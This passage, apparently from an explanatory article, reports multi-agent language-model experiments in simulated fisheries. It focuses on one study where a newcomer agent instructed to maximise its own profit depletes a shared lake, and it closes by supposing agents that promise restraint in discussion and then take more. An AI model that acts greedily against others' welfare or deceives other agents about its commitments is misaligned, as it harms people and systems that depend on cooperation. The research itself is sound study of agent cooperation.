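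Neither experiment had a stock that could run out. In a prisoner's dilemma, a model can cooperate just by choosing the cooperative move. In a fishery, a model trying to cooperate could still misjudge the harvest, as Schill and colleagues' cooperative groups did, or starve while the lake was full, as Mistral Large 3's agents did.

### One greedy newcomer

Piatti and colleagues tested whether a cooperative group could withstand an agent with a different aim. Four GPT-4o agents had three months to settle into a routine. A fifth then joined without knowing what had happened before, with instructions to maximise its own profit and disregard the others' welfare. The results, compared with ordinary groups of five, were:

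| | Ordinary group | With the greedy newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Games that lasted 12 months | 53% | 33% |
| Average months survived | 9.3 | 6.6 |
| Average catch per agent | 66 | 35 |
| Equality (100 = all equal) | 94 | 72 |

The survival rates correspond to eight and five games out of 15, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The falls in catch and equality are larger and in the same direction. The group did not always collapse. In one game the newcomer took a large catch at first, then reduced it over the following months after the others talked to it about their limits.

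These groups could defend themselves against the newcomer only by talking. They could not fine it or keep it away from the fish, as agents in the apple game could keep others away from apples with their beam. If the newcomer takes 20 tons per month from a full lake and the other four keep taking 10 each, the stock falls to 80, then to 40, and runs out in the third month. The four could save the lake by cutting their own catches to 7.5 tons each, but the newcomer would then earn more than twice as much as each of them.

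The laws in Rehm's fishery could in principle do both, but Rehm used the same model for every agent in a game and did not add a greedy outsider. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues likewise used four copies of one model with identical instructions. Agents owned and instructed by different companies would be a harder test, especially if a newcomer could promise restraint in the discussion and then take more than it had agreed to.
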